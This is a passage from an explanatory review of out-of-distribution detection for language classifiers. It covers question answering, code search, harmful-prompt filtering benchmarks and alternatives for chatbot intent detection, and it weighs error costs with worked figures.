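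At 80% accuracy, the best method answered about 630 more of the 8,000 questions in each test than a system relying on BERT's own confidence. About 500 of the extra answers were right and 125 were wrong. Using the third dataset for this method also worked better than using it to train BERT further. This is a real gain in service, although the questions came from research datasets rather than a live system.

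The result is also a reason not to reject every unfamiliar input. Half of the test questions were OOD, so a system that rejected all of them could answer at most 50%, less than the 56.1% this method achieved. Kamath and colleagues make the same point, noting that question-answering models often answer OOD questions correctly. However, every question in their tests had an answer in its passage, so the argument doesn't apply to requests that fit none of a classifier's intents.

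### Searching for code

Unfamiliar inputs also affect models that read program code. In *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yan, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied code search, where a developer describes a task in words and the model ranks functions that might do it. They replaced 15% of the test data with outliers: questions and code from the website Stack Overflow, descriptions with some words shuffled, and functions with artificial bugs.

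Mean reciprocal rank scores a search 100 if the right function comes first, 50 if it comes second and 33 if it comes third. By this measure, the average score of the search model GraphCodeBERT fell with the outliers from 69.2 to 65.9 on Python and from 69.1 to 65.0 on Java, a relative loss of 5% to 6%.

That loss comes from an average over mostly normal queries. If the outliers didn't affect how the model ranked results for the normal queries, the average score for the outliers would be about 41. The model did much worse on outliers than on normal queries, but it still often ranked the right function near the top. A developer might prefer those results to a refusal.

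After a detector filtered the test data, the search score rose to about 73 in both languages. Yan and colleagues point out that this is higher than the score after removing only the true outliers, probably because the detector also removed some poor-quality normal examples. But the average then covers only the queries the detector accepted, so it can rise without improving anyone's results. If three queries score 100, 100 and 10, rejecting the third raises the average from 70 to 100.

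The detector also had to be trained on outliers to recognize buggy code. A version trained only on normal data had an AUROC of about 49% on buggy code, no better than guessing. When Yan and colleagues replaced 1% of the training data with examples of each kind of outlier, AUROC on buggy code rose to 98% for Python and 91% for Java. They generated these bugs automatically by putting the wrong variable name in a function, and they say a pilot study with developers is still necessary.

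### OOD detection as a safety filter

*Trust The Typical*, described earlier, treats harmful prompts as OOD. It uses the reversed version of FPR@95, which is the false-alarm rate on safe prompts when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. On OffensEval, that rate is 2.0%. If 500 of 10,000 prompts were harmful, the detector would miss 25 of them and wrongly flag 190 safe prompts.

Ganguly and colleagues give 75.2% for the best competing method. That figure is for a filter called DuoGuard, but their results also include a lower one, 51.7%, for Perspective API, a commercial moderation service. The new detector is still far ahead on OffensEval. On Civil Comments, another set of toxic posts, Perspective API did better, with 14.1% against the new detector's 17.2%.

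Results were much worse on harmful requests written as instructions to an assistant. On MaliciousInstruct, the better of the detector's two versions flagged 59% of safe prompts, which would mean about 5,600 false alarms a day in the example above. On XSTest, where harmful questions look much like harmless ones, it flagged 81%. These figures support the earlier doubt about whether harmful prompts have to be unusual. But the detector did well on harmful requests disguised as a student's questions, with an AUROC of 98%.

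The near-perfect scores on specialised subjects have the same weakness as the comparison of safe prompts with tweets. The safe texts were general English prompts and the harmful ones were about subjects such as programming, so the detector could have succeeded by recognising the subject. The results in more than a dozen languages have a similar problem, since harmful Japanese text, for example, differs from safe English text in language as well as harmfulness.

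The detector is fast enough for practical use, adding between 1.5% and 6% to the running time when it checked a model's output every 20 tokens. But Ganguly and colleagues report only benchmark results, with no figures from a live moderation service. A developer who followed their approach and collected no harmful examples also couldn't set a threshold to catch 95% of harmful prompts, and would have to choose one based on the share of safe prompts it flags.

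### Alternatives to detection

If the classes stay the same and only the style or subject changes, a developer can instead use domain adaptation, which trains the classifier with unlabelled texts from the new setting. This could help a film-review classifier handle business reviews. Lang and colleagues explain that domain adaptation assumes a fixed set of labels, so it can't help a banking assistant with mortgage questions if "mortgage" isn't one of its intents.

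Another option is to train an extra "other" class on examples of unsupported requests. Qian and colleagues found that this caught 93% of unsupported requests from the same domain, compared with 81% for their own method, but only 33% of those from other domains, compared with 71%. The same-domain test requests came from the same held-out intents as the training examples, so the "other" class had in effect learned a few more specific topics. If many customers ask about the same unsupported topic, it may be simpler to add an intent for it, with a reply explaining where to get help.

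A chatbot can also ask the customer what they meant and offer two or three likely intents. The customer then has to send one more message, and Qian and colleagues warn that the chatbot looks unintelligent when none of the choices is relevant. Human review avoids that problem, but its cost depends on the number of messages. Annotators disagreed on about a quarter of the HINT3 messages, which suggests that reviewers too would need clear definitions of the intents.

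Prompting a large language model to choose an intent or reject the message requires no separate detector, though the earlier results on "none of these" answers were mixed. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found that a model's ability to reject OOD messages depends heavily on how many intents there are and how broadly the developer defines them. A version that uses the large model only for uncertain messages came within about 2% of the large model's performance and cut the delay by about half. The Telepathy Labs system works in a similar way, and between 4% and 30% of the OOD messages sent to the supplements shop never reached its large model, depending on the threshold.

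Choosing between such systems again depends on how much each kind of error costs. On the gaming chatbot's messages, a two-step method from *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* caught 95% of OOD messages but handled 41% of supported ones correctly. The Telepathy Labs system caught 75% and handled 56% correctly. With 708 OOD and 275 supported messages, the two-step method missed about 143 fewer OOD messages and mishandled about 40 more supported ones. The Telepathy Labs researchers consider the two-step method impractical because it mishandles so many supported messages. But it would be the better choice if a mishandled supported message cost a company less than 3.6 times as much as a missed OOD one.
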